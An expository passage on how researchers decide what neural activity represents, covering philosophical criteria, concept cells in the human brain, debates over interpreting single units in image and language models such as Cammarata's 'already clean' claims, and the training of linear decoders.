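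More experiments of the same kind would not settle whether the pattern means "food" or "small dark moving thing", because both descriptions predict the same firings and the same snaps, even for pellets. They differ only about which of these are mistakes. *What does it mean to represent?* (Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, 2022) suggests looking in the system itself for the standard of what counts as a mistake. A person who takes a rope for a snake can later discover the mistake, because the rope turns out to lack other properties of snakes, such as moving and biting. If a frog learned to ignore pellets after spitting out a few, that would be some evidence that it had been after food.

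Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya conclude that an ordinary feedforward network, in which signals pass only from input to output, has no representations in this sense. If it has learned to recognise age by wrinkles and labels a young face with painted wrinkles "old", it has detected the wrinkles correctly and has no way to detect anything else. This seems too strict as a general rule, since a misprinted map is wrong about a street even though the map has no way to detect the error. But the example shows how easily the readings "old" and "wrinkled" can be mistaken for each other when nobody has tested painted faces.

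### Why structure alone fits too much

Resemblance has another weakness, which the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about it, because a relation, in the logician's sense, is just a set of pairs. If three activity patterns are in a row, with p next to q and q next to r, we can pick any three things, such as a teaspoon, Paris and the number seven, and define a relation that holds between the teaspoon and Paris, and between Paris and seven. The three things then have the same structure as the patterns. The claim that the patterns share their structure with something, under some relation, therefore means only that at least three things exist.

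The natural reply is to allow only relations that matter for independent reasons, such as distance or similarity of colour. That helps a good deal, but the theory then no longer relies on structure alone. Symmetry also allows more than one match. If four patterns form an evenly spaced ring, they can be matched with the points of the compass in eight ways, and with the seasons in eight more.

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about computation in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose a simple machine passes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock left in the sun also passes through a series of physical states, which we can number 1, 2, 3 and 4. If we define "A" as "1 or 3" and "B" as "2 or 4", the rock has also passed through A, B, A, B. By this method, nearly any object carries out nearly any computation.

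David Chalmers and others answered that a real computer must also do the right thing in circumstances that never arise. A pocket calculator that has just added 2 and 3 would have given 9 if somebody had entered 4 and 5. Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock did, so they imply nothing about what it would have done with a different input.

The same trick works on a neural network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, note that if researchers may read the activity with any function they like, they can call any result the network's model of the world. A very complicated function could compute the model itself, so its success would only prove that the network had preserved the necessary information from its input. They therefore require the function to come from a class chosen in advance, such as weighted sums. Causal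 tests need a similar limit, because almost any algorithm can be made to fit a network if the mapping between them is unrestricted.

### Four conditions

An experimenter can test a reading of a pattern without first choosing a theory of content, as long as they know what would count against the reading. Four conditions, applied here to a pattern that supposedly means "dog", cover the main ways a pattern can correlate with something without meaning it.

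| Condition | What the reading "dog" requires | A finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The pattern helps to predict whether a new picture contains a dog. | On new pictures, predictions from the pattern are no better than guesses. |
| Use | What the network does about dogs depends on the pattern. | Removing the pattern leaves all of that behaviour as it was. |
| Possible error | The pattern can occur without a dog, and the network then acts as if there were one. | Whenever the pattern occurs without a dog, the network's behaviour suits something else that is there, such as fur. |
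| Specificity | "Dog" fits better than rival readings. | The pattern responds equally to wolves, or changing it disturbs answers about cats just as much. |

None of these refutations is conclusive. Baker and colleagues point out that when a decoder finds nothing, the information may still be present in a form that the decoder cannot detect. A network may also have a second route to the same answer, which takes over when an experimenter removes the first. Each finding could therefore mean that the reading is wrong, or that an assumption about how the network stores and uses the information is wrong.

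Harding has separate criteria for information, use and misrepresentation (error). Her criterion for information is that a probe succeeds on inputs outside its training set. As *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also notes, a probe is evidence of information, not of use. Harding's test for use is to remove the information and check that the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99 per cent probability and "are" at 1 per cent. If it uses the information that the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two closer to 50 per cent each. A switch from "is" to "was" would not be evidence of this use, because both verbs are singular.

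Her test for error reverses the procedure. If a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, a researcher might suspect that it wrongly represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher then changes the model's activity so that probes classify the word as a noun. If the suspicion was right, the model should now rate the sentence as more acceptable.

To be specific, both interventions must leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Otherwise, an experimenter trying to erase the distinction between singular and plural might also have disrupted the model's analysis of the sentence. Nobody can check every other property, and Harding presents her tests as an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees.

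Yetman accepts the requirements of information and use but drops the requirement of possible error, arguing that an incorrect representation can lead to success and a correct one to failure. A map of Toronto with the right highways and the wrong side streets works well for a driver who stays on the highways, while a driver who holds a correct map the wrong way round will get lost. This is a good reason not to infer a false representation from every failure, but a weaker reason to drop the requirement, since the Toronto example only makes sense if the map is wrong about the side streets even when nobody drives there.

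Li and colleagues have a causal test much like the condition of use, and add two requirements about where the information came from. No equally simple function should be able to recover the reading from the input, or from the output. For example, counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough map of the world's cities, so a direction for longitude inside a language model may reflect the text more than anything the model has computed. Such a direction could still meet all four conditions, so these requirements concern how much the network contributed, not what its activity means. Li and colleagues have no separate test for error. They allow the reading to match the world only approximately, but don't ask whether a mismatch is an error in the network or a fault in the reading.

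In a comparison published in April 2026, Baker and colleagues distinguish representations as information, as usable information, and as information that a system actually uses. This distinction explains why researchers in different fields treat error so differently. Suppose the brain's face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, responds the same way to an electrical socket that looks like a face. If representing only means carrying information, the activity represents "face or socket" and there is no mistake. If the information must be usable for some task, and the task is to find other people, the activity misrepresents the socket. If the system must actually use the information, there is a mistake when the activity leads the person to behave as if a face were there.

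Baker and colleagues do not rank these notions, because each serves different research. An engineer who wants to steer a robotic arm from brain signals needs only usable information. Reading ideas off activity requires actual use, and even that does not secure specificity. As Baker and colleagues say of the frog, an experimenter can establish that a neuron contributes to the snap without settling whether it represents food or small moving objects. (Readings that attribute beliefs face further demands, such as coherence among the beliefs.)

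### Predicting new cases

A reading can meet all four conditions on the examples that suggested it and still fail on a new one. A stricter test uses the reading to predict what will happen with inputs of a different kind. If a pattern found in photographs means "dog", it should also appear for a line drawing of a dog, but not for a photograph of an empty kennel. If it appeared for neither, a researcher would have to narrow the reading to something like "dog fur in a photograph".

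Testing a network on new cases also helps to rule out the possibility that it has only memorised a table of inputs and answers. Yetman discusses a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. When researchers removed a quarter of the tree of possible games from its training data, it still chose legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time in tests that included the missing quarter, for which a memorised table would have had no entries.

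In another experiment that Yetman describes, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model sixty examples of colour codes with their names, and asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time. The model scored 36 per cent when they rotated the codes, which changed every pairing of code and name but kept the relations between the colours the same. It scored 13 per cent when they shuffled the codes at random.

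So the model was relying on the relations between colours, as a theory of structural resemblance would suggest. The experiment also shows a limit of such theories, because the structure was the same before and after the rotation and could not alone have determined which code was "orange". The examples in the prompt had to do that. Yetman treats such results as strong evidence against a table, but not as proof of representation. A prediction about behaviour also does not identify which activity is responsible.

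### Doing without readings

Some philosophers doubt that readings are needed at all. Tim van Gelder made the best-known case in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), using the example of the device James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. An engineer could instead build a device that measured the speed, compared it with a target and calculated a correction. That device would contain a number that stood for the speed.

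Van Gelder argued that Watt's governor contains no representations. The engine's speed affects the angle of the governor's arms at every moment, and the angle affects the speed. Each angle corresponds to a single speed only while the engine runs steadily. After a sudden change of load, the arms lag behind, and the same angle can occur at different speeds. Van Gelder held that the right description is a pair of equations for how speed and angle change each other, and that much of cognition may call for the same treatment.

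William Bechtel replied that the arms do stand in for the engine's speed, since this is why anyone would connect them to the valve. The four conditions mostly support him. The angle of the arms carries information about the engine's speed, and if somebody clamps the arms, the engine no longer corrects its speed. If the hinge rusts so that the arms hang low, the valve stays open as it would for a slow engine, and the engine races. Specificity is less clear, because the angle might equally represent the speed of the spindle. But treating the angle as a representation adds little to what the equations already explain, and, as with the thermostat, few people would conclude that the governor has an idea of speed.

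Reading a pattern as representing something is more useful when that thing is absent. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya compare simple causal chains to a row of dominoes. Each tile falls because the one before it fell, and saying that its fall represents the earlier one adds nothing. But a person can plan tomorrow's route or talk about unicorns with neither present to respond to. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called such abilities "representation-hungry", and it is not obvious how equations that link a system to its present surroundings could account for them.

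In *Neural Representations Unobserved* (2024), Marco Facchin argues that if map-like representations are physical parts of the brain's mechanisms, neuroscientists should be able to observe them, but that reports of neural activity at various scales don't describe any. His argument is about representations that share a structure with what they represent, so it has less force against the view that a pattern only has to carry information the brain uses.

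Frances Egan takes a middle position in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). According to Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, she accepts that the physical states that represent things are real, but denies that any substantive relation connects them to what they represent. On her view, content depends on the purposes of the people giving the explanation. Experiments would still matter if she is right, because they could test whether changing a pattern changes the network's answers, even if the person explaining those answers chose to read the pattern as "dog".

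### What researchers call a representation

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested how researchers apply the word "representation". They sent 14,338 emails and advertised online. They analysed answers from 520 of the 736 people who completed the survey: 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. A large majority in each group said that cognition involves representations.

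The participants also read four short accounts of experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures of faces. After each, they rated six descriptions on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). The descriptions were that the activity represented the faces, was about them, identified them, carried information about them, responded to them or processed them. In three of the accounts, Favela and Machery varied one detail at random:

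- whether the response came from a single neuron or a whole brain area;
- whether the area responded only to faces or also to houses;
- whether participants learned only of the correlation or also that the area belonged to a wider network for recognising faces.

In the remaining account, an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house.

Neuroscientists and psychologists readily agreed that the activity responded to the faces, processed them and carried information about them. On "represents", their average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree". Individual answers also clustered around the middle, so the average did not come from two opposed camps. It made little difference whether the response came from one neuron or a whole area. Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when the activity responded only to faces, but the effect among neuroscientists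 was too small to be significant. Favela and Machery found no evidence that belonging to a wider network affected answers about "represents". Both groups tended to reject the statement that the brain had misrepresented the house.

Favela and Machery conclude that the concept is imprecise, and that researchers may need to reform it or give it up. Their later *Precis* of the study adds the option of living with the imprecision, as biologists have done with "gene". Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the survey, objects that a concept can be useful without settling what does and doesn't fall under it. For example, engineers model traffic with the mathematics of fluids, and a survey asking them whether traffic is a fluid would not show why the model is useful.

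Some of the neutral answers may also have a simpler explanation. The accounts described correlations, and at most said that the area was part of a network. None described an intervention on the area's activity, so a participant who thought that representation requires use had good reason not to commit either way. This explains the answers about the house less easily, because someone who already believed that the area represented faces should have been willing to call its response to a house a mistake.

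Baker and colleagues found a related gap when they polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 neuroscience conference. They asked which notion of representation people had in mind when thinking about their work, and which they relied on in their publications. Some said they thought in terms of actual use but published claims about usable information, or thought in terms of usable information but published claims about information alone, and nobody reported the reverse.

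## Recordings from single neurons and single units

The simplest way to interpret neural activity is to record one unit at a time. An experimenter places an electrode beside a nerve cell, or saves the value of one node in an artificial network, and presents as many stimuli as time allows. If the few stimuli that raise the unit's activity are all dogs, the experimenter calls it a dog neuron.

Calling a unit a "dog unit" implies that it responds to dogs and to nothing else. The recording directly supports the first claim, but supports the second only for the stimuli the experimenters thought to present.

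### Grandmother cells and cardinal cells

"Grandmother cell", the best-known name for such a unit, began as a joke. In 1969 Jerome Lettvin, who had helped describe the cells in the frog's eye, told his students about an imaginary neurosurgeon who operated on Portnoy, the Philip Roth character who cannot stop complaining about his mother. The surgeon located the thousands of cells that responded only to a mother, however she appeared, and cut them out. Portnoy lost the idea of his mother, and the surgeon moved on to grandmother cells. Charles Gross, who studied vision in monkeys, traced the story in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (2002).

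Horace Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception. He held that perceiving something corresponds to activity in a small selection of the brain's many high-level neurons. Each of these neurons stands for a pattern of events about as complex as what a word stands for, and a higher firing rate means greater certainty that the pattern is present. Representing a whole scene takes many such neurons, just as describing it takes many words. Barlow therefore proposed a larger number of "cardinal" cells in place of a single "pontifical" cell that sums up everything. His neurons are closer to words with a degree of confidence attached than to the true-or-false propositions that McCulloch and Pitts identified with impulses.

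In the same year, Gross and his colleagues reported a neuron in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a region that helps to recognise objects. None of the light patterns they projected had any effect on the cell, and they would have thought it unresponsive if somebody had not waved a hand in front of the screen. The cell then fired vigorously. The researchers spent hours cutting shapes out of paper to test it, and the silhouette of a monkey's hand produced the strongest response.

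### Jennifer Aniston and Halle Berry

The strongest evidence for Barlow's doctrine came from people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in these patients' brains to find where the seizures start, and the electrodes can also pick up single cells. In *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2005), Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from eight such patients in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

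In the first stage of each experiment, a patient saw around ninety pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, and the researchers noted which pictures made a cell fire. In the second stage, they showed several different pictures of each person or thing that had made a cell fire, mixed with pictures of other things. They then checked whether a cell's firing separated the pictures of one person from all the rest better than it separated groups of pictures chosen at random.

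Over 21 sessions, the researchers recorded 993 units, of which 343 were clearly single cells. The others were small clusters of cells whose impulses they could not tell apart. In all, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same thing. Of these 51, 38 responded this way to a person, six to a landmark, five to an animal and two to a kind of food.

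One cell in the hippocampus fired at every picture that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and barely fired at other faces. Another fired at photographs of Halle Berry, at a drawing of her, and at pictures of her masked as Catwoman, but not at other people in the same costume. It also fired at just her written name. Eight of the 132 responsive units fired for both a person and that person's written name.

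The response to the printed name matters most, because a photograph and a line of print share no visual feature that could explain why the cell responds to both. The cell therefore cannot simply be a detector for a hairstyle or the shape of a jaw. It also did not respond to other people dressed as Catwoman, which rules out the costume. Researchers now usually call such cells "concept cells".

### How many other things would the cell respond to?

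Ninety pictures are very few compared with everything a person can recognise. Suppose somebody knows 20,000 people, places and objects, and a cell responds to 108 of them, or 0.54 per cent. If an experimenter shows ninety of the 20,000 at random, the cell has a 61 per cent chance of responding to none of them and a 30 per cent chance of responding to exactly one. So among such cells that respond at all, 78 per cent will appear to respond to only one thing, although each responds to 108.

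The figure of 0.54 per cent comes from *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), by Stephen Waydo and colleagues, including Quian Quiroga. It is their estimate, inferred from the recordings, of the proportion of things that a typical cell responds to. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, this implies that each cell responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them, far more than one. The estimate could be too high, because an electrode easily misses cells that almost never fire, and because the researchers had chosen pictures that they expected the patients to know well.

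There were already exceptions in the 2005 study, where eight of the 51 consistent units responded to two different things. The team also found that the Aniston cell fired at Lisa Kudrow, who starred with her in the television series *Friends*. This is a problem for the label "Jennifer Aniston", but the response to Kudrow is hardly random. In 2015 Matias Ison, Quian Quiroga and Itzhak Fried showed patients pictures of a familiar person at a landmark. Some cells that had responded only to the person, or only to the landmark, began to respond to the other once the patient had learned the pair. A cell like this might stand for a person and whatever the patient associates with them, and ninety pictures of unconnected celebrities could not distinguish it from a cell that stands for the person alone.

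Concept cells do well on the condition of possible error. In 2014, Quian Quiroga and colleagues showed patients blends of two famous faces, after first showing one of the two faces to bias what they saw. A cell fired more to the same blend when the patient took it for the face that cell responded to most. The firing therefore followed what the patient thought was there, as one would expect of a representation that can be wrong. Recording alone cannot show whether the brain uses this firing. Testing that requires an intervention like the one in Lettvin's story, in which a surgeon removed every mother cell and found that the patient's idea of his mother had gone.

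### The cat-and-car unit

Artificial networks seem to solve the problem of too few pictures, because a researcher can record every unit at once and present millions of stimuli without tiring a patient. Researchers can also score neurons and artificial units in the same way. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) applied one measure of interpretability to units in four image networks and to 168 neurons from the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys, which had each seen 3,200 images.

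When tested with more stimuli, however, units often responded to less closely related things. In the best-known case, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described in *Zoom In* (2020) a unit that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The unit was in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They concluded that it was not responding to something these stimuli had in common, because some images synthesised to excite it showed whiskers and eyes, and others showed shiny bonnets. The case helped to persuade many researchers that networks store concepts in superposition.

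Single units seemed harder to interpret in language models. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found a unit that responded to French text and little else, but also one that responded to six unrelated phrases. In the same year, a project at OpenAI tried to explain units automatically. A language model read passages marked with a unit's activity and wrote a short description of what activated the unit. The model then predicted the unit's activity on other passages from the description alone, and the researchers scored the description by how well the predictions matched the actual activity. Cammarata, who had started the project, reported in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that about 1.7 per cent of the units were interpretable by the most generous measure.

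A convincing description of a unit can still be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated a unit in a language model. Sentences from different collections of text suggested different concepts, each of which looked coherent. The ninety-picture problem also arises here, even though anyone could have tested the network on more text.

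### "Already clean"

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, now thinks he and the rest of the field misread this evidence. In an essay published in October 2026, he argues that most apparent polysemanticity has much more ordinary causes than superposition, and that researchers can study a network's own units directly, without first training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to untangle them.

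On his account, the cat-and-car unit was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. If "V" is the right label, the unit should also respond to Vs that belong to neither, which we would not expect if the right label were "cat or car". But the frog's problem arises here too. If nearly every V in the training photographs belonged to a cat or a car, "V" describes what triggers the unit, while "cat or car" may describe what later units use it for.

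Cammarata also retrained versions of InceptionV1 with the same size and training data, but with architectural changes introduced later to help deep layers learn. In these versions, 99 to 100 per cent of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then varied the size of the improved network over a 300-fold range. In the smaller versions, units represented broader concepts, so that a single unit covered many kinds of car. If networks use superposition when they have too few units to give each concept its own, these units should have mixed unrelated concepts instead.

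This is a good test, and its result counts against superposition as the explanation for this network. It does not contradict the results of Elhage and colleagues, whose small networks did learn superposition, because the features in those networks were drawn independently and so included no related features, such as kinds of car, to merge. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* points out that a unit can also be polysemantic because the feature directions don't line up with individual units.

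For language models, Cammarata's main explanation is recursive generalisation, his term for a unit first learning to detect one thing during training and then also coming to detect related things. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This explains how the three came to share a unit, but somebody who sees the unit active would still have to look at the text or at other units to know which of the three it has detected.

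### What counts as one job

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. He estimated that about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

A pole is half of a unit, either its positive or its negative activity. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a block of units that processes each word's pattern separately. In most recent models, each of these units computes two weighted sums of its input. The first sum is called the gate, and a smooth function turns it into a number that is close to zero if the gate is very negative and close to the gate itself if the gate is large and positive. The unit's activity is that number multiplied by the second sum. With a gate of 3, the number is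 about 2.86, so a second sum of 2 gives an activity of about 5.7 and a second sum of −2 gives about −5.7. With a gate of −3, both activities are close to zero.

Such a unit can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, with opposite effects on later layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that the inputs that produce the two extremes are usually quite different. Counting the extremes separately is reasonable, because later layers can respond differently to positive and negative values. But it also makes the figure look better, since a unit that responded to French at one extreme and to car parts at the other would count as two poles with one role each.

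In his note on the 90 per cent figure, Cammarata sets no numerical cut-off. He writes that the share depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, on the layer, on how finely the circuits behind a unit are divided, and on what counts as "one thing". Related idioms in two languages, for example, could be one thing or two. In the small samples he has examined more closely, about 97 per cent of poles are not arbitrary mixtures if he considers only strong activations. He regards the overall number as a rough guide and included it because early reviewers wanted one.

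Weak activations affect how a unit is interpreted. One unit fires strongly at text about the *Titanic* and weakly at text about other voyages and steam engines. Its strongest activations fit two interpretations equally well. The unit might represent the *Titanic*, in which case, on Barlow's view that stronger firing means greater certainty, a weak response to a steam engine might mean "possibly the *Titanic*" and be a mild error. Or the unit might represent voyages in the age of steam, with the *Titanic* as its best example, in which case the weak response is correct.

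The essay drew both enthusiasm and doubt. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how a leading model works, and complained that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall state of the field. Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of units matter is still an open question.

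Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent are compatible, just as someone could correctly label nine in ten words of a foreign language and still be unable to follow a conversation. Potts's complaint was fairer in October than it is now, because Goodfire and others have since published much of the missing technical work.

Units in some other networks are harder to explain than Qwen's. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the most important units in AlexNet, an early image network, with its most important principal components, the directions along which its activity varies most. The components gave more complete explanations, and people found them easier to interpret. Cammarata could attribute this to AlexNet's old architecture, but *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a similar problem in a new language model. Automatic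 explanations of 100 of its units classified examples with an accuracy of only 0.605, where guessing would give 0.5. A model that predicted equally well, but was trained to have few units active at once, scored 0.866. How easy units are to explain evidently depends on how the network was built and trained.

### How many units a prediction needs

In November 2026 Goodfire released a companion paper with more measurements, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model. In such a model, the units of each layer form many groups called experts, and a small component called a router chooses a few experts for each token (a word or part of a word).

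The researchers first tested how many units matter at any one moment. For each token and each layer, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 units in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9 per cent, so the model keeps most of its predictive ability with 7.8 per cent of these units at a time. This also bears on the *Titanic* unit, because if weak activations have little effect on later layers, a reading based on the strong ones describes most of what the network uses. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own units give as sparse a description as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

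One model is weak evidence for a claim about neural networks. Later in November, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. They allowed each model's loss to rise by up to 2.9 per cent and measured how many units it then needed. Seventeen were "dense", meaning that they have no experts and every unit is available for every token.

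In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their units. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many units as the smallest, so it still needed more units in total.

| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Units needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
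| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

To someone reading a model's activity, the number of active units matters more than the share. To account for a single token in the largest Gemma, a researcher would have to interpret 286,000 active units. If Cammarata's estimate of 3 per cent for a different model applied here, about 8,600 of them could not be explained. It is also unclear how anyone would combine the other 277,000 labels into an explanation.

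The 7.8 per cent also excludes the shared expert in Goodfire's model, which is active for every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active units. When they ranked all the units together, the model needed 12 per cent to stay within the same rise in loss, which is still sparse but less so than 7.8 per cent.

Splitting a model into experts can also make its units look more selective than they are. If a router sends only legal text to an expert, a unit there will seem selective for one kind of contract even though it has never received non-legal text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the units looked almost as selective. It has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on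 the token. None of its measurements concerns what the units mean, and no study has yet tested Cammarata's 90 per cent figure.

### Testing the descriptions

More direct evidence about meaning comes from written descriptions. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on each unit and describe what it does, then tested the descriptions in three ways. A second model, given only the description, could distinguish passages that made the unit fire from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. When the researchers switched a unit off and replaced its strong activity with values predicted from the description, they reversed 73 per cent of the reversible damage. Models could also use the description to write text that activated the unit more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

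These results are far better than those of 2023, and the descriptions predict new cases, which the old practice of looking at a few top examples never did. But the 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence of specificity than it seems, because random text is easy to tell apart from the passages that activate a unit. The description "the *Titanic*" would separate shipwrecks from recipes even if the unit responded to all shipwrecks. Passages about the *Lusitania* would be a harder test. False alarms are a further problem for units that rarely fire. If a unit fires in one passage in a thousand, and its description wrongly predicts firing in 5 per cent of the others, there will be about fifty false alarms for every passage that activates the unit.

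The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects more generally to the choice of text. People read a network largely to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations, so the descriptions should also be tested on nonsense, patterns that the model must learn on the spot, and prompts designed to make it misbehave. A unit that means "Colorado" in ordinary prose may not mean the same in such text. Goodfire's example of a Colorado unit turned out to have a rare second role related to tornadoes.

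Shabalin and Piotrowski, who worked with the AI company Anthropic, tested how well an automatic judge could tell one unit's examples from another's, and how much this depended on how strongly the examples activated the unit. Units did about as well as the features of a second network trained to imitate the layer when the examples came from the very top of each unit's range, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. When the model Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", the layer they examined had no unit for red and represented it with a combination of three active units, each of which also responded to unrelated things.

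Tigges and colleagues accept that some units are polysemantic. They claim that a unit's important activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent of its range, serve one role or a few, and that a short description can cover them. This claim is much more modest than calling the units "already clean", and the evidence for it is good.

### Naming a unit after its effects

All of these labels are based on what excites a unit. In a language model, one can also examine a unit's effect on the output, because each unit adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activity, to the pattern that later layers read. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for a question about a password-cracking program and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and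 in both cases the unit made the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of what activates the unit does not mention John.

This is the disagreement between Neander and Millikan about the frog, but here both readings are easy to check. The mechanisms that produce the unit's activity suggest a different content from the mechanisms that use it. Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. Some units that seemed polysemantic may therefore have had a single function that researchers missed because they looked only at the input. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used units chosen in this way to steer models' behaviour about as well as methods that need training.

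It is still hard to establish what a network uses by studying one unit at a time. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of units that repeatedly influence predictions together. One group, six of the 86,016 units in six layers, makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The probability of the model's preferred next word averaged 0.57, and removing the six units changed it by 0.42 on average. The researchers also removed nearly all the other units in those layers, keeping the six and four more that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts. This changed the probability by only 0.08.

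Such groups are far from a complete account, since they explained the contribution of a single layer for only 10.3 per cent of new prompts. But the six units show how testing units one at a time can mislead an experimenter about which ones the network uses. They are redundant, so removing any one of them does almost no damage, and the experimenter could easily conclude that none of them mattered.

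## Decoding concepts from many units at once

A probe, which brain researchers call a decoder, predicts a concept from the activity of many units together. It learns from examples how much weight to give each unit.

### Training and testing a decoder

Suppose a researcher wants to tell from a network's activity whether it is looking at a dog or a cat. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Show the network many pictures, record the activity pattern for each, and label it "dog" or "cat".
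2. Set some of the labelled patterns aside.
3. Using the other patterns, choose a direction and a cut-off so that dogs score above the cut-off and cats below it.
4. Score the patterns from step 2 and count how many fall on the correct side.

With two units, the dogs might produce the patterns (3, 1) and (4, 2), and the cats (1, 3) and (2, 4). Weights of 1 and −1 give both dogs a score of 2 and both cats a score of −2, so zero is a sensible cut-off. A new dog with the pattern (3, 2) scores 1, so the decoder correctly labels it a dog. A new cat with the pattern (2.5, 2) scores 0.5, so the decoder mislabels it as a dog. This decoder is linear because it only adds up weighted activity levels. A nonlinear decoder has one or more layers of its own units between the activity levels and the score, and can detect more complicated relations.

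The second step is needed because a brain scan can contain hundreds of measurements, while an experiment may include only a few dozen pictures. With at least as many measurements as pictures, some set of weights will almost always separate the pictures perfectly, even if the labels are random. To use all their data, researchers repeat the procedure with a different part set aside each time and average the results. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*, which describes software for such analyses, gives an example with twelve runs of brain scans. The decoder is trained on eleven runs and tested on the twelfth, and this is repeated until each run has been used once as the test. Leaving out a whole run is safer than leaving out scattered scans, because scans from the same few minutes share noise unrelated to the pictures.

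A decoder's accuracy means little until we know what guessing would achieve. With two equally common labels, guessing is right half the time. If nine photographs in ten contain no dog, a decoder that always outputs "no dog" scores 90 per cent. Small tests can also mislead, since guessing by coin toss gets at least 14 out of 20 right about 6 per cent of the time. An accuracy reliably above the guessing level shows that the activity differs between dogs and cats, but not what the difference is.

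### Faces, houses and shoes

*Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, 2001) used patterns of brain activity to test whether the brain handles each kind of object in its own area. Six people looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and meaningless images while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measured the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. fMRI gives one number for each voxel, a block of tissue a few millimetres wide, so each number reflects the combined activity of a great many nerve cells.

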